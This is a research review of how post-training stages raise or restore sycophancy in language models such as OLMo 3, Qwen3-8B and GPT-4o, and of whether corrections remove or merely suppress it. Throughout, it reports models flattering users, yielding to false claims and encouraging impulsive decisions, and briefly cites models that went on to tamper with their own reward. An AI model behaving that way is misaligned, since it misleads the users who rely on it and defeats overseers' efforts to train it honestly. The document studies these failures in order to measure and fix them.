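Sycophancy corrections typically use 1,000 to 10,000 examples, far fewer than the preference data in a developer's main training run. If a developer corrected OLMo after SFT and then ran the standard DPO stage, the larger DPO dataset would work against the correction, and inspecting the preference pairs would not reveal the conflict. Later preference training on only 10,000 similar pairs is less of a concern, since that many barely changed the flip rate. Comparing dataset sizes gives only a rough guide, because learning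 rates and the number of passes through the data also matter.

Whether the correction would survive the larger run depends on how DPO raises the flip rate, which these experiments don't establish. The rise from 12.5% to 31.6% is a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds. If DPO adds the same shift to any starting model, a copy corrected to 3% would end at about 9%, still well below the uncorrected model. If DPO instead moves the student towards a flip rate that its teachers determine, the corrected copy would also end near 32%.

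All 15 students started from the same checkpoint, so comparing them can't distinguish between the two possibilities. The researchers also trained Tülu 3 on OLMo's preference data, and its flip rate rose from 11.4% to 28.6%. This result is consistent with both possibilities, because the two models started with almost the same flip rate. Running the same DPO stage on a corrected and an uncorrected copy of one checkpoint would show which is correct. The data, settings and starting checkpoint are public.

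The neutral-looking pairs limit the covariance theorem's use as a warning, though they don't contradict it. The theorem concerns the reward for giving in when a user objects, which DPO never computes separately. The student learns to resemble the chosen model on ordinary prompts, and this carries over to conversations in which a user pushes back. A developer can measure the reward gap on such conversations directly, but can't infer it from how often the preference data favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would cancel the gap if the developer can detect agreement reliably.

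### How much sycophancy precedes preference training

Yang and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They tested three open model families after each training stage and found that most of the sycophancy had appeared by the end of SFT. Their "rebuttals" test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer, and their "opinions" test measures how often it sides with the user on survey questions. Their "advice" test measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing. Scores are percentages, and 50% is neutral on the opinions test.

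| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
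| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and the SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoints that followed preference training. None of SmolLM3's three scores rose at that stage, even though its developers used APO, one of the methods that made OLMo more sycophantic in the other study.

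The pretrained models abandoned more correct answers than any of the later versions in the table, and they agreed with the user on more than 70% of opinion questions. Huang and Cai cite work on OLMo-2 in which a tendency to follow suggested answers appeared within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. The pretrained models' scores call for some caution because these models often produced rambling or broken text. On the advice test, only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent enough to count. Still, the scores suggest that if later training pulled a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, its rebuttal score would rise and the other two would fall.

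Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophancy. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. These scores are weaker evidence than the tests, because the highest-scoring datasets in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consisted of maths problems about named people, which suggests that the direction partly tracks tone or the presence of characters. In all three model families, chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones, as expected if preference training pushes towards sycophancy.

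Preference training may also have had an earlier, indirect influence, because much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already undergone preference training.

### The same checkpoints under different tests

Both groups tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, so the training can't explain their disagreement, but their tests differed. Blank and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly, which favours easy ones, and read off a single answer letter. Yang and colleagues used school maths and medical questions with free-form answers, which GPT-5.4 mini marked as right or wrong. All of their rebuttals named a wrong answer, and some added an invented explanation or citation. Half of the rebuttals came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer.

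Naming an answer seems to matter most. In an appendix, Blank and colleagues report six further challenges that did so.

| OLMo 3 7B, flips to a wrong answer | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, maths | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |

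When the user named a wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already agreed almost every time, so DPO had little room to increase the rate. The large increase appeared only with vaguer challenges. DPO raised the maths score by 6.6 points but lowered the medical score by 4.5, and the 3.3-point rise in the combined score hides these opposite effects.

Both groups found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage reduced flips, from 11.4% to 7.0% in one study and from 50.9% to 45.1% in the other. When Blank and colleagues replaced that stage's preference data with pairs written by the two Qwen models, flips after vague challenges rose to 27.0%, while flips to a named wrong answer fell from 71.4% to 59.7%. The same training run can therefore appear to increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how the tester phrases the objection.

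The flat 97% does not show that DPO leaves a correction intact. As in the homework example, the uncorrected model had almost no room to get worse, whereas a corrected model that gave in to 20% of named answers would have plenty. Yao and colleagues attribute some of the conflict in this literature to flip rates that mix the user's influence with the firmness of the model's answer. Neither of these studies separated the two.

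The last stage of OLMo's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, barely changed how often the model flipped after vague challenges but raised its agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, the largest increase of any stage for that model. On political questions, agreement rose from 75.2% to 93.0%. Tülu 3 had a similar final stage and its opinion score rose by only 1.5 points, so this kind of training does not always cause a large increase. Neither group explains why it did in OLMo. A developer who corrected a model before this stage and checked only its flip rate afterwards could miss a large rebound in agreement with users' opinions.

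### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

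OpenAI trained its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable responses.

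A weighted sum shows how this can happen without any single signal changing. Suppose that the main signal gives correcting a user 1 point more than agreeing, while the ratings give agreeing 1.5 points more than correcting. With weights of 90% and 10%, agreeing earns 0.75 less overall. With equal weights, it earns 0.25 more. At an optimization strength of β = 4, those are log-odds shifts of −3 and +1, enough to take a model that starts at 40% down to 3% in one case and up to 64% in the other. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor a sycophancy score.)

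Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that users' thumbs ratings favour agreement more than independent raters' ratings do. Users rate responses to their own prompts, and independent raters are less likely to share a user's mistake.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. Its automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. That was a poor safeguard, since a model trained partly on users' approval should do well when users judge it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

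The case is limited as evidence about durability. A reward applied during training held sycophancy in check, so the case doesn't show later training wearing away a finished correction. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, but doesn't say whether this one started from the previous version's weights. The update also changed several things at once, and OpenAI reported no comparison that isolates the effect of the user ratings. The case does show that restraining sycophancy can depend on a reward that must stay strong in every later round of training, and a company that corrects a model once and then trains it on user ratings has no such reward in place.

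## Whether the tendency is removed or only suppressed

If a correction only suppresses the mechanism that produces sycophancy, later training would just have to weaken that suppression to bring the behaviour back, whereas it would have to teach the behaviour from scratch if the mechanism had been removed.

Researchers have tried to distinguish removal from suppression by reading models' internal activations, disabling parts of the network and retraining corrected models on sycophantic examples. Nearly all of this evidence about durability is indirect. One experiment measured a corrected model's sycophancy after further training, but that training consisted of openly sycophantic replies.

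### Suppression, removal and rerouting

Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves the mechanism that produces it usable. After removal, the model would have to learn the behaviour again because no usable mechanism remains. A third possibility is rerouting, in which the model reaches honest answers through a new mechanism while the old one remains but no longer affects the answer.

A toy formula makes the differences concrete:

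log-odds of giving in = −3 + c·x − b

Here x is the strength of an internal signal that used to drive agreement, c is how much the answer depends on that signal, and b is any resistance that the correction added. The −3 stands for everything else that makes the model stick to its own answer, including any new route. The numbers are invented.

| State of the model | x | c | b | Gives in | Gives in if x rises by 2 |
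|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 5 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 98% |
| Suppression | 5 | 1 | 4 | 12% | 50% |
| Rerouting | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

A linear probe would find the signal x after either suppression or rerouting, so it could not show which had occurred. Changing x would distinguish them, because the answer changes only if it still depends on x. The model should relearn sycophancy most slowly after removal, because it has to rebuild both x and its influence on the answer. After suppression it only has to lose the added resistance, and after rerouting it only has to start using a signal it already computes.

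| Test | Suppression | Rerouting | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Sycophancy returns under stronger pressure or wording that gets past the block | Sycophancy stays low wherever the model uses the new route | Sycophancy stays low |
| Probe for the old signal | Still works | Often still works | Works no better than on a model that never had the tendency |
| Relearning | Faster than in a control model | Probably faster | No faster |
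| Strengthening the old signal | Sycophancy rises | Little change | Little change |
| Disabling what the correction added | Sycophancy returns | Sycophancy may return, or answers may simply get worse | Sycophancy does not return |

Real corrections could combine these, for example by removing part of the machinery and suppressing the rest.

Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a series of tasks beginning with sycophancy sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Training away the sycophancy reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and a test for sycophancy alone would miss the tampering that remained.

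### Four corrections of the same model

The most detailed attempt to apply these tests to sycophancy is a 2026 blog series by a single researcher, who also published the code. In the first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the researcher began by training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to be more sycophantic. The training set used 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with four kinds of social pressure, such as a user claiming that a professor had given the wrong answer. Qwen generated about 3,200 replies that went along with the user, ranging from mild agreement to lavish flattery.

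Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on these replies for 147 steps raised the model's overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. The score averages three rates: agreement with wrong suggestions, the flip rate, and flattery in feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The training data contained only factual questions, yet flattery of bad arguments rose from 3% to 39%.

The researcher then corrected the sycophantic model with DPO, using 3,074 pairs in which the honest reply was the chosen one and the sycophantic reply the rejected one. The frozen reference model was the sycophantic model itself. DPO training depends on how far the model has moved from that reference:

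ρ = log(p(honest) / p_ref(honest)) − log(p(sycophantic) / p_ref(sycophantic))

DPO loss = −log σ(βρ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Once ρ is large, the loss is close to zero, so further training changes the model little. The overall score fell to 0.268, almost back to its starting value.

Later posts tried three other methods on separate copies of the sycophantic model. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* covers SimPO, which uses the same pairs but has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two replies. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* covers IPO, which keeps the reference but has a different loss:

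IPO loss = (ρ − 1/(2β))²

This gives ρ a fixed target, which was 5 in the run the researcher evaluated. The pressure to change grows with ρ's distance from it. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* covers GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, a reward model trained on the same pairs scored them, and training reinforced the replies that scored above the group's average.

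| Version of Qwen3-8B | Overall sycophancy | Flip rate | Accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Made sycophantic | 0.467 | 60.0% | 48.5% |
| Corrected with DPO | 0.268 | 26.4% | 57.7% |
| Corrected with SimPO | 0.176 | 10.4% | 55.8% |
| Corrected with IPO | 0.281 | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| Corrected with GRPO | 0.169 | 8.2% | 53.1% |

SimPO and GRPO made the model less sycophantic than it was originally. When a user suggested that "House, Hogline, Hacks, and Button" were ice hockey terms, the original model and the DPO version accepted this and gave made-up hockey meanings. The SimPO version correctly identified them as curling terms.

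None of the four corrections fully restored the original accuracy. The IPO model lost the most accuracy, and training pushed its ρ to 35, far past the target of 5. The GRPO model hedged on 18.4% of its answers, the highest share of any version. Its low flip rate also calls for some caution, because every challenge in that test named a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

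### The relearning test

To test relearning, the researcher trained the DPO model and the original Qwen3-8B on the sycophantic replies for 50 steps, with the same settings and order of examples. Every five steps, the researcher measured each model's sycophancy gap, which is how much more sycophantic the model is with pressure from the user than without it.

The DPO model's gap was 0.280 after five steps, whereas the original model's gap had reached only 0.255 after all 50. The researcher concluded that DPO had left the sycophantic pathway intact and that it "just needed a nudge to reactivate".

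This is direct evidence that a correction can fail almost immediately when the later training data is openly sycophantic, but it doesn't show what happens with ordinary data. It also doesn't measure the retained effect, because the researcher did not retrain an uncorrected copy of the sycophantic model for comparison.

The speed difference is weaker evidence than it seems that DPO only suppressed the sycophancy. The DPO model had trained on these replies for three passes before the correction, and DPO then used sycophantic replies from the same data as the rejected half of its pairs. The original model had never trained on any of them. Some of the difference could therefore come from earlier training on the texts and their gushing style. A model can quickly relearn a phrase such as "You're absolutely right!" without having kept a general tendency to defer to users.

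The way the researcher built the model also favoured a quick return. The DPO adapter sat on top of weights that already included the sycophantic training:

DPO model = original weights + sycophancy adapter + DPO adapter

Retraining could bring the sycophancy back by cancelling part of the last term, whereas the original model had to learn something equivalent to the middle term from scratch. An ordinary correction also adds a change on top of weights that produce sycophancy, so sycophancy could return quickly there too. But cancelling that change would return the model to its ordinary level of sycophancy, 0.256 in this case, not the 0.467 that the researcher had trained in.

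Artificial sycophancy may also be easier to switch on and off than the ordinary kind. The researcher added it with one adapter in 147 training steps, whereas ordinary sycophancy develops over pretraining and several later stages. The test also compared only one run of each model.

A fairer control would have the same training history apart from the sycophancy. The researcher could fine-tune a copy of the original model on the same questions, with equally enthusiastic replies that agreed with users only when the users were right. That copy would go through the same amount of DPO, until its sycophancy matched the corrected model's. Both models would then train on new sycophantic examples, with different questions and a different writer. If the corrected model still learned faster, familiarity with the texts could not explain the difference.

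It would have been easier to compare the DPO model with the existing SimPO, IPO and GRPO models, which had been through the same sycophantic fine-tuning and so had similar prior exposure to the data. If the GRPO model had relearned sycophancy much more slowly than the DPO model, that would have been good evidence that the correction method affects how much of the mechanism behind sycophancy survives. The posts on those methods report no relearning test.

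A control is harder to find for an ordinary corrected model, because every earlier version of it was sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models already agree with users' opinions and abandon correct answers. Relearning tests on ordinary models may therefore have to compare several corrections with one another.

### Probe scores that changed between posts

The researcher also looked for the old sycophancy in the corrected models' activations. For each of Qwen's 36 layers, the researcher trained a linear probe on the sycophantic model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether its reply would be sycophantic. The researcher then applied the same probes to the other models without retraining. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, and the table gives averages over the layers.

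| Model the probe was applied to | First report | IPO post | GRPO post | Final post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.611 | not reported | not reported | 0.661 |
| DPO | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.784 | not tested |
| SimPO | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.676 | not tested |
| IPO | – | 0.365 | 0.538 | not tested |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.665 | 0.651 |

The probe still worked on the DPO model but did no better than guessing on the SimPO model. The researcher proposed that DPO's reference model, which was itself sycophantic, had preserved the internal signal. However, IPO uses the same reference model, and the probe did even worse on the IPO model than on the SimPO model, so the reference model alone cannot explain the difference.

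The researcher then ran the probes on all six models together for the GRPO post, and the scores changed considerably. DPO still had the highest score of the four corrected models, but SimPO's score rose from 0.503 to 0.676, and its p-value fell from 0.154 to 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Two analyses of the IPO model led to opposite conclusions. In the first, the researcher erased the direction that best separated sycophantic from honest replies, and a new probe worked as well as before (0.814 against 0.811), so the signal seemed to be spread over many directions. In the second, the same procedure reduced the probe's score from 0.982 to 0.372, which suggested that nearly all of the signal lay in one direction.

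*My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, the last of these posts, used a newly trained sycophantic model and a smaller set of 500 prompts. It can't settle the DPO figure because the original DPO model no longer exists. The probe scored 0.651 on the GRPO model and 0.661 on the original Qwen, which had no sycophantic training. The part of the signal that this training added seems to be gone, or at least unreadable to this probe.

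It is also unclear whether the probe's score on the original model reflects sycophancy or question difficulty. The user was wrong in all 500 prompts, so the probe only had to predict which questions would make the model give in. Models give in more readily when they are unsure of an answer, so a probe that recognised difficult questions could do fairly well on any model, including one with no mechanism specific to sycophancy.

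Another problem is that the researcher labelled each model's prompts by that model's own behaviour. Suppose a correction left every activation unchanged and altered only the last step before the answer, so that the model now gave in on a different set of questions. The probe's output would be the same, but its score would fall because the labels had changed. A low transfer score can therefore result from changed behaviour as well as from a changed internal signal.

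GRPO looks most like rerouting. Probes trained on the GRPO model averaged only 0.541, yet the model was among the least sycophantic in the series. The researcher suggested that it had learned a new way of producing answers that left the old features "irrelevant rather than absent". The probe results don't establish this, because they estimate x in the toy formula and rerouting is a claim about c. Measuring c requires changing the old signal and checking whether the answers change. The researcher proposed experiments of this kind as the next step.

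### Signals that a model needs in order to disagree

To correct a user's mistake, a model must in some way represent what the user believes and that the belief is false. Both should be readable in the activations of a model that never gives in to users. Finding either one after training to reduce sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that a tendency to agree has survived.

For example, the least sycophantic model in the last post of the blog series, with an overall score of 0.166, was trained with DPO on pairs in which a much larger model had revised the sycophantic replies according to written principles. A new probe trained on this model predicted sycophantic replies better than one trained on the sycophantic model, with scores of 0.877 and 0.853 at their best layers. The correction had apparently made the distinction between sycophantic and honest replies clearer, and the model usually gave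 the honest one.

The same issue affects *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a larger study of attention heads in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between prompts in which the user was right and prompts in which the user was wrong. A second ranking used the difference in output between true and false statements when no user gave an opinion. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

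These heads seem to help models avoid agreeing with users' mistakes. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging plain statements barely changed (from 69% to 70%). Without these heads, the model could still distinguish true statements from false ones, but it had lost something it needed to contradict the user.

Pandey then trained two models against sycophancy with DPO. The user was wrong in half of the 1,000 preference pairs and right in the other half, so a model could not do well by always disagreeing. As a control, Pandey gave another copy of each model the same amount of training on the same prompts, but swapped the chosen and rejected replies at random so that the pairs did not consistently favor either kind of reply.

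To see whether the internal signal had changed, Pandey trained a probe to classify the user in a prompt as right or wrong, then tested it on plain true and false statements.

| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy before DPO | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy after DPO | 2% | 28% |
| Probe score before DPO | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score after DPO | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score after shuffled DPO | 0.843 | 0.676 |

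The probe scores changed by less than 0.03, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. That margin is fairly narrow for a test with 200 statements. On a similar test of Gemma, the 95% confidence interval extended about 0.06 either side of the score, so a small real change could have gone unnoticed.

Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit without removing it. That may be true of the circuit, but the probe was trained to detect whether the user was wrong, not whether the model was about to agree. That signal would remain whether sycophancy had been removed, suppressed or rerouted. If it had disappeared, the corrected model would probably have been worse at detecting mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can reduce sycophancy without damaging the model's ability to detect a user's error, but it doesn't show what happened to the tendency to agree.

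Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same pretrained weights, but the newer model's updated post-training left it much less sycophantic (3.5%, compared with 39%). Erasing the direction associated with the user being wrong raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one, which would put them at about 50% and 31%. The newer model thus depended more on this direction to resist users, but even without it was less sycophantic than the older model, so the direction can't account for the whole improvement.

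A correction could also fail because later training damages the model's ability to detect users' errors while leaving its tendency to agree unchanged. Sycophancy would rise, and an observer might mistake this for the return of a suppressed tendency. Testing how well the model still detects users' errors after later training would help distinguish the two.

The same heads often also responded to disagreements over opinions, but in a nearly perpendicular direction. Silencing them had small and inconsistent effects on opinion sycophancy. Pandey's findings therefore apply mainly to factual sycophancy. All the tests used a single turn, so they do not cover models that abandon an answer after the user objects to it.

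### Yielding to pressure and learning from evidence

Sycophancy can be removed on its own only if the model has separate components for it, and it may not. Giving in to a mistaken user is similar to accepting a correction from a reliable source, since in both cases the model changes its answer because of something in the conversation. If the same components produce both behaviors, removing them would also make the model resist valid corrections.

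*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two behaviours separately in four open models. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The questions came from four datasets, covering misconceptions, little-known people and places, fact-checking and mathematics.

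They then trained the models with DPO to keep correct answers under pressure. Across four models and four datasets, yielding fell in 12 of the 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at learning from evidence on at least one of the two measures. The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-8B on the fact-checking questions, where yielding fell by 32.9 points and correct use of the reference note fell by 53.7 points.

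Some of the nine losses were little more than a point, but each counts the same as a large one. On the questions about little-known people and places, Llama-3.1 yielded 41.9 points less often and used evidence about 10 points more often, so the two behaviours can change in opposite directions. The training failed altogether on Qwen3-8B, which had been the most resistant model at the start but yielded more often on all four datasets afterwards.

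Training on both goals together did better, but in seven of the 16 results it improved one behaviour and worsened another. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies led to similar trade-offs, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

To look for a cause, Ma and colleagues ranked the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each behaviour. On the misconception questions, yielding and learning from evidence shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons, whereas two random sets of 50 would almost never share any. The average changes in activation also pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84).

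That similarity probably overstates how much of their mechanism the two behaviours share. The researchers compared both the pressure and the evidence with a conversation that had no second message. Any follow-up message would change the activations in some of the same ways, if only because the model has to answer again, and this would appear as overlap. Comparing both with a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would show how much of the similarity is specific to changing an answer.

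A pruning experiment avoids this problem because it changes the model and measures what happens. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for weights that supported sycophantic answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 512 examples in which the model had given in to the user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss on the sycophantic reply:

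predicted change in loss ≈ −w × (∂loss / ∂w)

A large positive score means that removing the weight makes the reply less likely. The researchers left the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers unchanged and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights, out of billions in total, to zero.

Llama's rate of yielding to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with familiar wording, and from 84.7% to 48.6% when the user objected after the model had answered. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming mostly changed by a few points or less.

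Reliable sources also influenced the pruned models less, even though none of the examples used to choose which weights to prune had mentioned a reliable source. The next table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved a model towards the answer the claim named. In the rows about reliable sources, the model's original answer was wrong and the source gave the right one.

| Model and claim | Before pruning | After pruning |
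|---|---|---|
| Llama, user names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama, reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen, user names a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen, reliable source names the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced useful corrections more than it reduced sycophancy, but in Qwen it reduced sycophancy more.

The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. The new set shared 38.8% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%, which is about the most one could expect, so the overlap between the two behaviours was a little under half of the maximum. A set of weights chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1%.

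The results support a partly shared mechanism, though part of it may be more specific to users, since most of the weights in each set were not in the other. Pruning did not consistently reduce flattery or validation of users in personal advice, which again suggests that those forms of sycophancy work differently.

Tests of recent commercial models fit this account. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed a source described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the user's suggestions were correct, so Opus rejected many useful corrections. In another test, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that only a private grader would see their answers. The models followed the user's false belief about as often as when the user would see the answer. At least on factual multiple-choice questions,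 models seem to agree with the user more because they treat the user's claim as evidence than because they seek approval.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy is more localised than this. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* traces it to a single weight matrix in 10 of 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Weakening the main direction in that matrix reduced sycophancy, and strengthening it made models sycophantic on neutral prompts. But weakening it too much also damaged other abilities, which suggests that the same part of the network supports more than sycophancy.

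If factual sycophancy mostly comes from giving users' claims too much weight, a good correction would lower that weight without reducing it to zero. Later training could raise it again, even if the training data contained no flattery. For example, many companies train models to rely on search results, documents and tool outputs, which rewards changing an answer in response to the context.

Ma and colleagues trained models only to learn from evidence. This worked in 13 of the 16 results, but in seven of those 13 the models also yielded more often to unsupported pressure. On the misconception questions, Llama-3.1's yielding rose by 20.7 points. The evidence is indirect because these models had not first been corrected for sycophancy, but it suggests that a common kind of later training could cause a rebound even with no sycophantic examples in the data.

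## Methods meant to make the reduction last

To make a sycophancy reduction last, developers can add a safeguard to the later training or change the earlier training so that its effects hold up better. Researchers have tried both, though rarely with durability as the main question, and most measured sycophancy only once, at the end of a single run. In two of the projects below, researchers taught a model a desired behaviour and then trained it further, but they tracked behaviours other than sycophancy. In a third, researchers measured sycophancy after further training, but they started from models they had deliberately made sycophantic.

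### Capping agreement in the reward

Preference training increases sycophancy when agreeing responses carry more reward, so one remedy is to take the extra reward away. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that would do this. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they require the trained model to agree no more often than the model it started from. Many models would meet that condition, and they pick the one closest, by KL divergence, to the model that ordinary preference training would have produced. Training reaches it with a corrected reward:

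corrected reward = reward − λA

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(average e^(β × reward) for agreeing / average e^(β × reward) for correcting))

As before, A is 1 if a response endorses the false belief and 0 if the response corrects it, and β is the strength of optimization. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which ordinary training would multiply the odds of agreeing. The penalty multiplies those odds by e^(−βλ), which cancels the factor exactly. If ordinary training would make agreement less likely, λ is zero and the reward is unchanged.

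The penalty is the same for every agreeing response to a given prompt. It therefore doesn't change the relative odds of any two agreeing responses, or of any two correcting responses, so the model can still learn about clarity or detail from the reward.

The λ needed depends on how hard the training optimizes. In the earlier example, every correcting response has a reward of 1, while a tenth of the agreeing responses have a reward of 4 and the rest 0. At β = 0.5, no penalty is needed. At β = 1, λ has to be about 0.85, even though agreeing responses have a lower average reward. A penalty chosen in a short trial could therefore be too small for the full run.

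For a corrected model, the guarantee caps the rate of agreement with mistaken users at the rate of the copy used as the starting point in the formula. The cap is 10% if that copy agrees with them 10% of the time, but rises to 40% if the developer reuses a copy saved before the correction that agrees 40% of the time.

Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts. This version limits only average agreement, so agreement could still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an imperfect one tends to learn to exploit its mistakes. The result is a theorem, and nobody has yet reported training a model with the minimal correction or then training that model further.

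*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) tested an earlier, cruder penalty of the same type. The researchers trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to score responses for sycophancy, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A language model wrote up to 32 responses to each request, and they kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the user's stated opinion influenced the chosen feedback more under the ordinary reward and less under the penalised one. The language model's weights never changed, so the experiment could not test whether a trained reduction in sycophancy would survive further training.

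Penalties like these apply to responses that agree or disagree with a user. They would have applied to little of the OLMo 3 preference data. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy rose greatly with training on that data, though it contained hardly any sycophantic examples.

### Reliance shaping

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed that harder case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Their method, reliance shaping, lets a model represent sycophancy internally but penalises it for using that representation to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

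They begin with the SFT checkpoint. At one layer, they take the difference between its average activations with and without sycophancy and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction v. DPO then trains the model as usual to increase the margin between the chosen and rejected responses (ρ in the earlier DPO formula). For each example, the researchers also calculate how far the margin depends on v:

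reliance = (change in the margin per unit of movement along v) × (position of the activation along v)

total loss = DPO loss + λ × average of reliance²

Suppose an activation lies 2 units along v, and moving it one more unit would raise the margin by 0.5. The reliance is then 1, and the example adds λ to the loss. If the margin did not depend on v, the reliance would be zero for any activation.

Fel and colleagues tested reliance shaping on OLMo 3 7B, with the preference data and type of challenge that Blank and colleagues had used. They wanted a model as resistant as the SFT checkpoint and as capable as the one after DPO. Reliance shaping came close on both counts, with capability measured by the average of six benchmarks. Filtering the data, adjusting the rewards of individual examples and inoculation prompting all did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy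 by making the model learn less of everything. Reliance shaping also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. It depends on the exact penalty, since versions that measured reliance by adding noise along v, or by swapping in another example's position along v, failed.

It isn't entirely clear what the direction v represents. When the researchers had a language model describe the text that activated it most, the descriptions mainly mentioned formatting, boilerplate and the boundaries of passages. They mentioned agreement or stance only for the first eight layers. The better evidence that v is related to sycophancy is that adding it to the activations makes the model more sycophantic.

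The method also aimed only to hold the model at the level of its SFT checkpoint, and the test used vague challenges such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." When Blank and colleagues instead named a specific wrong answer, the same checkpoint gave in almost every time. A method that holds a model at that level would leave this weakness in place.

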